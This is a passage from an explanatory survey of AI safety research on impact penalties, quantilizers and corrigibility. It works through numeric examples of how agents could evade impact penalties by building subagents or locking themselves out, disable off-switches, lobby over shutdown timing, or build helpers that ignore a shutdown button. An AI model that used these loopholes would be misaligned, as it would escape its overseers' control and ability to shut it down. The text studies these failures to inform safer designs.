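Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all such undoing and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the robot would leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that the robot would then keep collecting reward after finishing, and so have a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that impact penalties need a new baseline. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a fixed number of steps and measures impact against doing nothing over that period. A subagent that stayed idle until the period ended would escape this penalty too.

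### Why an agent would limit its own options

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. He showed that an attainable-utility penalty can make an agent time-inconsistent even when no subagent is available.

This simplified version of his example uses the stepwise baseline and invented numbers. A robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The blue button, worth 1, is 8 moves away, and the path to it comes within 3 steps of the red button before leading away. The robot's attainable utility for the red button rises from 0.70 to 0.86 on the way in and falls back to 0.70 on the way out. Without discounting, these changes add up to 0.32. With a penalty weight of 2.5, the total penalty is 0.80, which exceeds the discounted reward of 0.66, so the robot stays where it is.

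Now suppose the robot can lock itself out of the red button for the next 14 turns. The soonest it could press the button is then the fifteenth turn, so its attainable utility drops from 0.698 to 0.463. With the weight of 2.5, this drop incurs a one-time penalty of 0.59. The robot can then walk past the red button without further penalty, because waiting for the lock to open always takes at least as long as walking to the button would. The walk earns 0.66, so locking itself out and going is now better than staying.

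A simple lock works better against a two-sided penalty under the stepwise baseline than under the inaction baseline, because the robot is penalized for its lost power only once. Armstrong finds a similar motive under the inaction baseline, where the robot would gain by ensuring it could never reach the button in *fewer* than 7 turns.

This robot gives up the option of pressing the red button, even though it was never going to press it, because the penalty depends on its having that option. The pessimistic agent described earlier wanted to bind its later self because they disagreed, and the later self would otherwise wait. This robot has no such disagreement with its later self.

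Armstrong traces the problem to the penalty's use of a maximum over everything the agent could do. Removing an option changes the maximum and so changes the penalty. If the penalty depended only on the state of the world, as in twenty billion questions, it would be an ordinary reward function and the agent would gain nothing by removing options. But designers could describe the lock as part of the world. The agent would then be formally consistent, but it would still steer itself into a state where the lock was on.

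An agent can get the same benefit by handing the job to a successor that cannot turn towards the red button, or by building a subagent, which Armstrong regards as a more finely adjustable kind of restriction. Turner agreed that time-inconsistency pointed to a central problem and thought that solving it would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. He also suggested that an agent giving something up to limit itself might gain power only in the narrow form its task requires, which is what the designers wanted.

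### Turner's repair

In 2020, Turner proposed a new formula intended to close these loopholes. He relied on a conjecture of his, that an agent with no wish to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. An agent usually wants power in order to do better at its own task. Turner therefore reasoned that the penalty should measure the agent's ability to do that task, not its ability to collect unrelated rewards. He reached the final formula in four steps:

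1. **Use the agent's own reward as the yardstick.** The task reward R replaces the auxiliary rewards. A subagent can hold A's ability to press a red button constant while making A much better at its task. It cannot hold A's ability to earn R constant and also raise it.
2. **Ignore immediate reward.** The penalty compares only the reward still attainable after the current step. Otherwise the agent would incur a penalty for every bit of reward it earned. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing as much reward as possible in a single step is safe.
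3. **Rescale.** The old formula divides by what the agent could attain after doing nothing, so the penalty shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner divides instead by the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.
4. **Penalize only increases.** The agent already wants to earn R, so it does not need a penalty for becoming worse at earning it. Cautious plans often give up some ability to earn R, and should not incur a penalty for that.

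Let V_R(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s, and Q_R(s, ∅) the most it could collect if it first did nothing for one step. For an action a, the final penalty is:

λ × max(V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

If the denominator is 0, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

For example, suppose a job takes nine steps and pays 1 on the ninth, with γ at 0.95. At the start, V_R(s) is 0.663. A useful step raises the attainable reward by 0.035, to 0.698, while doing nothing leaves it at 0.663. Doing nothing for a step loses 0.663 − 0.630 = 0.033. The penalty for the useful step is λ times the ratio of the gain to this loss, or about 1.05λ, and it is the same for each of the first eight steps. The discounted sum of these penalties is about 7.1λ, so the agent does the job if λ is below about 0.09 and otherwise does nothing.

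Turner checked the final formula in one of the earlier gridworlds, where an agent can disable its off-switch and then finish the level. With the original penalty, the agent disables the switch when λ is at most 1. Finishing earns it a reward of 1 but also a penalty of about λ, because ending the level destroys its ability to collect any auxiliary reward. With the final formula, the agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125, because it is penalized for each efficient step towards the goal, though no longer for finishing.

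The new penalty is an improvement in that the agent accepts shutdown under a wider range of settings. But λ multiplies different quantities in the two formulas, so the two thresholds do not show that the new penalty is eight times safer. An agent that accepts shutdown may also do nothing useful. Turner left open whether the formula would produce suitably mild behaviour in richer environments.

He proposed starting λ high and lowering it slowly until the agent did something helpful. This avoids catastrophe if a catastrophic plan always incurs a much larger penalty, say ten times larger, than any reasonable plan. Naiff and Goel doubt that people could rely on this method, because the agent may change abruptly from useless to harmful, with no safe and useful range in between, and may foresee long-term effects that the people adjusting λ do not.

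### Objections to the repair

Armstrong replied that the agent, A, could still build a subagent, using a trick that forum user Ofer had pointed out. Suppose building takes five turns. A programs the subagent so that if A finishes on time, the subagent spends the sixth turn holding A back and starts the task on the seventh. If A finishes a turn late, the subagent starts the task immediately, also on the seventh turn. At each stage, pausing for a turn is exactly as good as continuing to build, so continuing doesn't increase the attainable reward and the penalty is 0. Once the subagent is running, A does nothing, which never brings a penalty.

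This trick gets around the first step of Turner's repair because V_R(s) already includes the best plan available to the agent. If building a powerful subagent is close to the best way to earn R, the agent's ability to earn R is high before it starts, and carrying out the plan need not raise it. Turner's argument shows that a subagent has no reason to hold down A's ability to earn R, but not that A's measured ability will rise when a subagent takes power.

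Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's complaint that an agent can undermine the penalty whenever it can restrict its own future actions. He acknowledged that the problem remained after all his other improvements, and that this was some evidence that it was hard. He thought the evidence was weak, because critics had repeatedly declared earlier versions of attainable utility hopeless over problems that turned out to be fixable. That history is a reason to keep working on the problem, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's objection.

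Krakovna objected that the new formula could no longer prevent side effects. An agent whose penalty depends only on its ability to do its own task has no reason to avoid breaking a vase. Her more serious example is an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its work, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that doesn't make it better at designing viruses.

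Turner accepted that the formula was unsuited to ordinary side effects. He had designed it for superintelligent systems, which he expected to avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over them and would object. Krakovna was not convinced by the conjecture behind this, because an AI could cause a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war without seeking power.

Krakovna also suspected that an agent with this penalty would either do nothing or maximise its reward, depending on λ. This happens in the nine-step job, where the agent takes the fastest route for any λ below the threshold and does not move for any λ above it. She wanted to see a test in which an agent could do a task modestly, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing, and reliably chose the modest option.

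Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the idea behind the formula made sense, because he did not see how an agent could work towards a goal over many steps without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours or finding steel with fewer defects would count as increasing capacity. Turner still felt that the idea had some merit, but he did not offer a definition that settled these cases.

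About a year later, Turner conceded much of this. He agreed that it was odd to penalize an agent for moving towards its objective, and said he now preferred to penalize the agent's average gain in power across many goals, rather than its gain in ability to pursue its own goal. He had also become pessimistic about finding a simple formula for what he wanted. Averaging across many goals brings back the auxiliary rewards, and with them the loophole that the repair was meant to close.

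Turner later added a more general warning to his proposal, that it is a mistake to think of a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. In his view, reward shapes the computations inside a system during training, but the system may not end up wanting reward. If he is right, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward might not produce an agent that cares about its impact, whichever penalty formula the designers use.

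### Measuring the world instead of the agent

Penalties that depend only on the state of the world avoid the subagent problem most directly, and some later proposals take this form. Naiff and Goel describe one that Griffin and colleagues published in 2022. If d_t is the distance between the actual features of the world and the baseline features at step t, each step's penalty is γd_(t+1) − d_t. In the discounted sum of these penalties, the intermediate terms cancel. If the actual and baseline features start out the same, only γᵀd_T remains, where T is the final step.

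The robot can therefore open a door without a lasting penalty if the final state matches the baseline, whether the robot or a helper closes the door. But a helper that did nothing until after step T would not affect the total, so designers would have to choose a final step late enough to include whatever the helper might do.

Naiff and Goel also suggest that people could rate the impact of various outcomes and developers could train a separate classifier on those ratings. They expect people to agree more about what counts as a large impact than about what is good. Supporters and opponents of an invasion would both call it a large change. If the classifier rated outcomes regardless of which machine caused them, using a subagent would not help the agent avoid the penalty. The agent might still learn to manipulate the classifier, and Naiff and Goel call for studies of how often that would happen.

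## Agents that do not maximise: satisficers and quantilizers

Armstrong's robots get round a penalty because they search for the highest-scoring plan, which often exploits a flaw in the formula. An agent that stopped at a good enough plan might never look for the flaw. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes this case with an AI asked to paint one car pink. An AI with an impact penalty would still try as hard as it could to push its impact towards zero, so even a subtle fault in the penalty would tend to make it fail. A mildly optimising AI would paint the car without disturbing much else, and then stop.

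An agent with a modest goal may keep pursuing it even after it has almost certainly succeeded. Suppose the utility function gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 still beats one that succeeds with probability 0.999, so a maximiser keeps using resources to reduce the remaining doubt. It might paint every car it can reach in case the first one doesn't count. To prevent this, designers have to change both the agent's goal and how it chooses between plans.

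### When "good enough" includes a maximiser

Suppose a satisficer accepts any successor with an expected utility of at least 8. If another satisficer would score 8.3 on average and a maximiser 9.9, both are acceptable, and the rule doesn't favour either.

A satisficer could lose its restraint without building a whole successor. Arbital points out that at many steps in an agent's reasoning, picking the highest-ranked candidate is as easy as picking a good one at random. The agent could therefore acquire maximising parts one at a time.

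Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes a stronger claim, which rests on an inequality. If U is the utility function and E stands for expected value, then

E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

This is because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. He adds that a satisficer's own plan may be complicated, but if it can already rewrite itself, it may find it simple to become a maximiser and carry out the plan that way. He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers program exceptionally good rules against becoming maximisers.

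Several readers objected that a satisficer would be indifferent to becoming a maximiser, and they seem right about cases like the one above. The inequality shows that the maximiser scores higher, but an agent with a threshold of 8 is equally satisfied with 8.3 and 9.9. Armstrong's point about simplicity is a reason to expect the agent to find the rewrite early in its search, which is still worrying, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the rewrite.

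A reader called BruceyB gave an example of a satisficer with a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected score is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser, she would take the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Rewriting herself as a maximiser is the only option that meets her threshold, so she does it.

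Sally has this motive only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. At 8.5 or below, she expects to do well enough as she is. Between 9 and 10, she would refuse the first prize anyway, so a rewrite would change nothing. Like the pessimistic agent that expected to wait after seeing its signal, Sally wants to bind a later self who will choose differently than she would now.

She could also avoid the problem by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and keeping to it. Armstrong concludes that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. One reader replied that it would still be milder than a maximiser, because several strategies may pass the threshold and the agent can choose among them with whatever tie-breaking rule it started with. With a threshold of 8.5, for instance, Sally could choose either strategy. Armstrong also suggests that an agent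 that can't work out every strategy in advance might become a maximiser as a precaution.

### Attempts to repair the threshold

One repair is to cap the number of paperclips that count towards utility, instead of capping the expected number. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If paperclips after the ninth add no utility, the gamble is worth almost nothing, and the agent prefers to make 9 for certain. But this agent is still a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and like the car painter it will take extreme measures to increase the probability that it has made 9.

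Another reader proposed a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would reject an unrestrained paperclip maximiser as its successor, because it would make too many. But it might still approve of a successor that controlled much of the world to keep the number within the range. A rule that expected utility must never again fall below the threshold fares no better, because the agent could satisfy it by blinding itself so that it received no bad news.

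The threshold also permits waste. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 that has found a policy worth 0.98. It could just as well choose at random between that policy and one worth 0, picking the worthless one about 3 per cent of the time, and still meet its threshold on average. A "meliorizer", which replaces its current policy only with a better one, avoids this deliberate waste. It will approve of a successor that is also a meliorizer, but becoming a maximiser may look like a bigger improvement, so its restraint is not stable either.

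### Quantilizers and the limit on rare acts

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one action at random from that part of the distribution.

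Suppose human engineers who need help with a job hire someone or use an ordinary tool 99 per cent of the time, write a clever script 0.9 per cent of the time, and build an unrestrained maximiser 0.1 per cent of the time. Suppose the maximiser scores highest and the script second. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only those two options, and it writes the script with probability 0.9 and builds the maximiser with probability 0.1. An ordinary maximiser with the same options would build another maximiser every time.

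The general rule is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If D(a) is an action's trusted probability and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now give each action a cost c(a), which can be any number from 0 up. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

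Taylor's bound holds for every such harm, including those nobody thought to write down. A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If the trusted distribution carries a small chance of an enormous loss, 100 times that chance may be unacceptable.

MIRI explains that quantilizing helps with successors because building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice, but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the maximiser would score. The quantilizer's caution therefore depends on the distribution. One based on an office cleaner's actions would probably work well, but one based on an AI engineer's might not, since the engineer's job could include building strong optimisers.

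The quantilizer in the example is not reflectively stable by Yudkowsky's strict definition, because it sometimes builds a successor that lacks its restraint. It would be stable only if the trusted distribution gave every such successor a probability of 0. Otherwise, it has a limited chance of losing its caution at each choice.

### Many choices

If the quantilizer makes 20 independent choices like the one above, the probability that it builds a maximiser at least once can reach 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the engineers made those choices, the probability would be only about 2 per cent. Raising q to 0.1 lowers the quantilizer's maximum to about 18 per cent. With q at 0.01, keeping the maximum below 1 per cent would require the trusted distribution to give the maximiser a probability of no more than about 5 in a million in each choice.

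Harm can also come from a combination of ordinary acts. Suppose a dangerous machine needs three parts, and the trusted distribution picks each part independently with probability 0.01, so it picks all three with probability one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each part separately may pick each with probability 0.1, and so all three with probability 0.001, which is 1,000 times as high. If it draws a complete plan instead, it is at most 10 times as likely as the trusted distribution to pick all three.

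Choosing complete plans is therefore safer when a maximiser takes several steps to build, but it does not help when one step is enough. In that case, about 2 per cent of the engineers' 20-step plans would include building a maximiser. Those plans could fill the entire top 1 per cent, and a 0.01-quantilizer would then always choose one of them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, set out when the guarantee holds. He split what designers want into a reward they state and one they leave unstated. If the unstated part can only subtract, and subtracts at most k on average from the demonstrated behaviour, then a quantilizer loses at most k/q to it, or 0.5 when k is 0.05 and q is 0.1. If the unstated part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

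Carey also compared the methods in three simulated tasks. In each one, an agent that maximised the stated reward exploited it. One such agent, rewarded for moving a car to the right, parked it on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finishing line. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, with q at 0.01. In a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer. None of the agents could build a successor, so the tests provide little evidence about delegation.

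### How generations compound the risk

If each successor uses its predecessor's behaviour as the trusted distribution, the bound weakens from 1/q to 1/qⁿ after n generations. With q = 0.1, the first quantilizer draws from the top tenth of the original distribution, the second from the top hundredth, and the third from the top thousandth. A designer might choose this arrangement for convenience, because the predecessor has worked well and its records are plentiful.

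The table follows an act that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the original distribution and that every generation ranks highest.

| Generation, with q = 0.1 | Probability if each generation trusts its predecessor's output | Probability if each generation trusts the original distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0001 |

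By the fifth generation the act is certain, even though every agent in the line is a correct 0.1-quantilizer. Checking each agent against its predecessor would not reveal a fault, because each step raises the act's probability by no more than the factor of 10 that the design allows. Copying the design exactly does not preserve the caution, just as it does not when a subagent inherits an impact penalty word for word.

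Designers can avoid this by keeping the original distribution for every generation. The bound on each choice then stays at 1/q no matter how many generations there are, although the risk still adds up over the number of choices. But later generations can't do anything the original distribution leaves out, so they can improve only by predicting better which of the trusted actions will work.

Designers could also let the distribution shift between generations but limit how much the original bound can weaken in total, and divide that allowance among the generations. For example, three generations with q at 0.46 each weaken the bound by a factor of about 10 in total, the same as a single 0.1-quantilizer. This requires knowing the number of generations in advance.

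The agent's choice of successor could undo either arrangement. A successor that relies on its predecessor's output will usually score higher than one tied to the original distribution, so the quantilizer will rank it higher. If the original distribution gives such a successor a probability of 0.002, a 0.1-quantilizer may build it with probability 0.02. The people in charge would be safer if they stored the distribution and q where the agent could not change them, and required every successor to use that copy.

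*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method for learning systems that, much like a quantilizer, caps how much more likely a new policy can make an action than a policy already known to be safe. The cap lets engineers estimate the new policy's expected loss by reweighting records from the safe policy. For example, if 1 per cent of the safe policy's actions lead to a loss of 1 and the cap is 5, the new policy's expected loss is at most 0.05. Unlike Taylor's bound, the estimate covers only a loss that someone has defined and measured. If engineers repeatedly treated each new policy as the next safe one, the cap relative to the original policy would grow from 5 to 25 to 125, so fresh measurements at every round would be very important.

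### A quantilizer that improves its own standards

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) considers a system designed to change its trusted distribution. People supply the first distribution and scoring rule. The system quantilizes over question-answering programs, and the programs it selects supply the distribution and scoring rule for the next round. Demski wanted this because people can't write down a perfect scoring rule and might do better with a system that learns to improve it.

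If the trusted distribution leads to catastrophe with probability c, a single round raises this to at most c/q. Over many rounds, the bound gets worse until it guarantees nothing. Random selection can also produce a poor scoring rule, which can select poor programs that supply the next scoring rule, and the process has no built-in way to recover. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

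He also sketched an argument that the idea might still work if each round gets much better at recognising catastrophes, because the risk per round could then fall fast enough for the total to stay small. A comment on the post suggests requiring each round to halve the risk. If the first round's risk were 0.1 per cent, the total would then stay below 0.2 per cent however many rounds followed. But the earlier programs would estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

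The same comment suggests sampling only small changes to the current system and stopping when no candidate improves on all the earlier ones. It adds that "small" is hard to define, because a new program might answer nearly every question as before yet prefer a successor whose values are the opposite of its own.

### The search for stable mildness

Yudkowsky uses "other-izing" for the open problem of finding a way of choosing that is not maximising, satisficing or meliorizing. According to Arbital, it should suit an agent with limited computing power and be at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. It should also let people set how hard the agent optimises, and that setting should last. Building a second AI that optimises hard must not count as mild, even if building it takes little effort, but building one that is equally mild might.

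This requires a measure of optimisation that includes everything the agent sets going. Such a measure runs into Armstrong's difficulty with the boulder. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a chosen state, and it is hard to say where ordinary tools end and optimisers begin. Yudkowsky regards the quantilizer as possible progress because it isn't indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser, but he doubts that it is quite what designers want. If a good long-run future is very unlikely under the status quo, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of it.

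LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build, and lists several later proposals. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to sequences of decisions and showed how to compute the resulting policy efficiently. Her version assumes that the costs of separate decisions are independent, which is false for the machine with three parts.

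*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason to limit optimisation. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy, a reward that stands in for what people actually want, will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in an astronomical number of bits. An agent whose capabilities are sufficiently restricted can improve on present conditions with a much simpler proxy, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". The benefit lasts only as long as the restriction, and an agent that ranks plans by the proxy may rank removing the restriction highly. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on pessimism instead of mildness, and their agent optimises at full strength for most of its actions.

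Another approach puts the restraint back into the utility function. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, a researcher who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AIs calls quantilizers similar in spirit but prefers a different kind of risk aversion, in which each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent values an amount of resources at its square root. A guaranteed 25 units is worth 5 to it, while a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 units is worth about 3.2, so it takes the 25. It would also reject a successor that cared only about the average amount, because that successor would take the gamble.

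This agent maximises expected utility, so the argument for goal preservation applies and its risk aversion should survive self-modification. However, it is not mild, because it holds back only while the ambitious plan looks risky. A more capable successor with the same values would try to obtain the 1,000 if its probability of success were above 16 per cent.

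## Passing on the willingness to be shut down

People who can switch an agent off have some protection if its other forms of caution fail. But if the agent has built helpers that ignore the switch, they can keep working after it is turned off. Designers therefore need an agent that accepts shutdown and builds only systems that accept it. Utility indifference, the best-known design, removes much of the agent's motive to resist its own shutdown but gives it no reason to build helpers that accept shutdown.

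### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction. They set at least four requirements:

- The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as shutdown buttons, or at least tell the programmers about the fault.
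- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. It may therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

They then study a small test case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should have an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. If no one presses the button, it should pursue its normal goal.

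If designers only add a shutdown routine to the agent's code, an agent that can edit its own code has a reason to delete the routine, just as it had with the habit stored outside the utility function. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that designers can instead put shutdown into the goal itself. The combined goal uses a normal utility function, U_N, to score histories in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, to score those in which someone does. An agent with this goal would write a shutdown routine for itself if it found that it lacked one.

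The combined goal creates a new problem, because the agent may expect more utility with the button pressed than without, or the reverse. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated factory that can build ten cars per step. A petrol car gives the agent 2 units of utility, and an electric car gives 1. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on a petrol car gives −2. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one if lobbying has any effect.

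The agent stops lobbying if the reward for an electric car after the press is raised to 2, because it then earns 2 per car either way. At 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Designers would have to find the exact balance before they started the agent, and in a real factory they could not know it. Armstrong proposed having the agent calculate the balance itself.

### How indifference fails to reach the helper

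Soares and colleagues study a version of this idea with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action a₂. Its utility is:

- U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if its observation o shows no press
- U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o shows a press

The adjustment f makes the two cases equally attractive after every first action:

f(a₁) = E(U_N, given a₁ and no press) − E(U_S, given a₁ and a press)

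The first term gives the agent all the utility it would have received without a button press, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts any utility it would get from shutdown, so it has no reason to seek a press either. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then f is a constant and only U_S depends on what it does next.

Suppose the kitchen robot is writing the software for a helper. Making the helper obey the shutdown button takes extra work, which counts as a loss of 1. If someone presses the button and the helper keeps going, U_S is −100.

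| | Obedient helper | Unstoppable helper |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 9 | 10 |
| U_S if someone presses it | 0 | −100 |
| Adjustment f | 9 − 0 = 9 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Total utility after a press | 0 + 9 = 9 | −100 + 110 = 10 |

The unstoppable helper scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and the obedient one scores 9. Raising the penalty to a million would not help, because f would rise by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will take any action that gains it something under U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss under U_S. In their example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

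An owner who tested the button on the robot would see the robot shut down. But the robot will not give up anything to get a helper that stops too, because it is indifferent to its own shutdown. It would want an obedient helper only if it cared how badly things went after a press, and f cancels that concern.

Without f, the robot does care which helper it builds. If the chance of a press is 10 per cent, the obedient helper is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the unstoppable one 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot builds the obedient one. But disabling the button and building the unstoppable helper would be worth 10, so the robot would give up as much as 1.9 to do that. In this example, each version of the formula gives the designers either a robot that leaves the button alone or one that builds an obedient helper, but not both.

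Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their conditions. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button cannot also put effort into preparing its helpers for a press. They ask how much effort it should make, and warn that "at all costs" is not a safe answer, since the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

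They also do not favour simply adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. An agent motivated to avoid the penalty would search for loopholes in its wording, and they think it is a mistake to run such a search even if it will probably fail. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Armstrong's robots found ways to build helpers despite an impact penalty, which is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

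### Other ways to balance the button

Indifference also gives the agent a reason to build a machine that shuts it down after bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. Suppose it instead builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so no press is worth 10. Indifference gives a press the same value as no press, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

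Arbital discusses a rule that gives the shutdown case a fixed weight of 25 per cent, whatever the true chance of the button being pressed. Under this rule, the obedient helper is worth 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 and the unstoppable one 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5. This gives the robot a strong reason to build a helper that stops, which fixes the failure of inheritance in this example. But the odd incentive remains. If an asteroid were almost certain to hit the Earth, an agent with this rule would commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid struck, as though the commitment made a strike less likely.

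Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a version in which the agent treats the shutdown button as cut off from its causes, so the agent gains nothing by linking the button to a coin or an asteroid. According to Arbital, there is a suspicion that this agent might misbehave because it assigns almost no probability to the actual world.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower question, whether an agent that learns from rewards will learn to avoid interruptions. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there, so interruptions don't lower its estimates. Sarsa, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions it takes, can learn to avoid situations that lead to interruption, but a simple change corrects this. Their analysis assumes that the agent cannot modify itself, so it doesn't cover what such an agent would build.

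Armstrong later tried a switch that works through probability. The agent gets utility from its ordinary task if a hidden fact is "run", and from shutting itself down if the fact is "stop". It is unsure which is true. If the evidence makes it 99 per cent sure of "stop", it could still build an unrestricted helper to do the task and then shut itself down. Building the helper loses it almost nothing if the fact is "stop", and earns it the task's utility if the fact is "run".

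A reader suggested giving no task utility to any history in which the agent shuts itself down, which removes this particular motive. Armstrong thought the change might help but admitted that the agent could still build unrestricted helpers, because building them did not directly hurt it. In the terms used earlier, the design is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, and he thought the same was true of most indifference designs.

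### What later designs establish about successors

Later designers have given the agent better reasons to accept its own shutdown, but they differ more in what they establish about the systems it builds.

| Design | Why the agent accepts shutdown | Do its successors accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | The layer balances the rewards before and after a press | Claimed as proved for non-hostile worlds |
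| Shutdown instructability | The definition requires obedience | Depends on what counts as shutdown |
| Incomplete preferences | The agent has no preference about when shutdown comes | Left open |
| Corrigibility Transformation | Blocking a change earns nothing extra | Added by a further modification |
| Five ranked utilities | Waiting for approval outweighs the task | Assumed in the definition of the action that creates them |

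Holtman makes the strongest claim, that his safety layer solves the failure Soares and colleagues found. He says his agents meet all five conditions set by Soares and colleagues, including the one on successors. He proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where no outside force is strong enough to break it. His agents also have an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer.

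Holtman's model avoids Armstrong's difficulty with the boulder because it doesn't need a definition of "subagent". It treats helpers, people and falling apples alike as parts of the physical world, and the agent's possible actions include commands to any helper that might ever exist. But the simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, because the simulator gives it a copy of that world's physics. The simulations therefore cannot show whether an agent with imperfect knowledge would recognise a helper that won't stop. Holtman also reports that a later paper of his describes an agent that meets all these conditions and is still less corrigible than people would want.

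In 2023, Carey and Everitt published conditions for a safe arrangement between an agent and a person. As *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates them, the agent must shut down whenever the person tells it to, the person must tell it to shut down whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and immediate shutdown must be worth at least 0 on average. Carey and Everitt prove that these conditions together guarantee that the person does not lose by using the agent.

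This restatement leaves out helpers. If "shutdown" covers only the robot, the robot can obey the order while its helper keeps breaking dishes. If it covers everything the robot has started, the definition includes inheritance, but a designer still has to find an agent that satisfies it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent ranks histories in which it runs for the same length of time, but has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. The aim is an agent that will not give anything up to delay or hasten its own shutdown. But histories in which the agent runs equally long can differ in what a helper does afterwards. Suppose the robot shuts down at step 5 in two histories, and in one of them a helper ignores the button and finishes the kitchen. If the robot values a clean kitchen whenever it comes, it prefers that history.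 If it values only what happens before its own shutdown, it has no reason to want a helper that keeps running after it, but also no reason to give anything up for one that stops. The condition on preferences therefore does not determine whether helpers inherit the willingness to be shut down.

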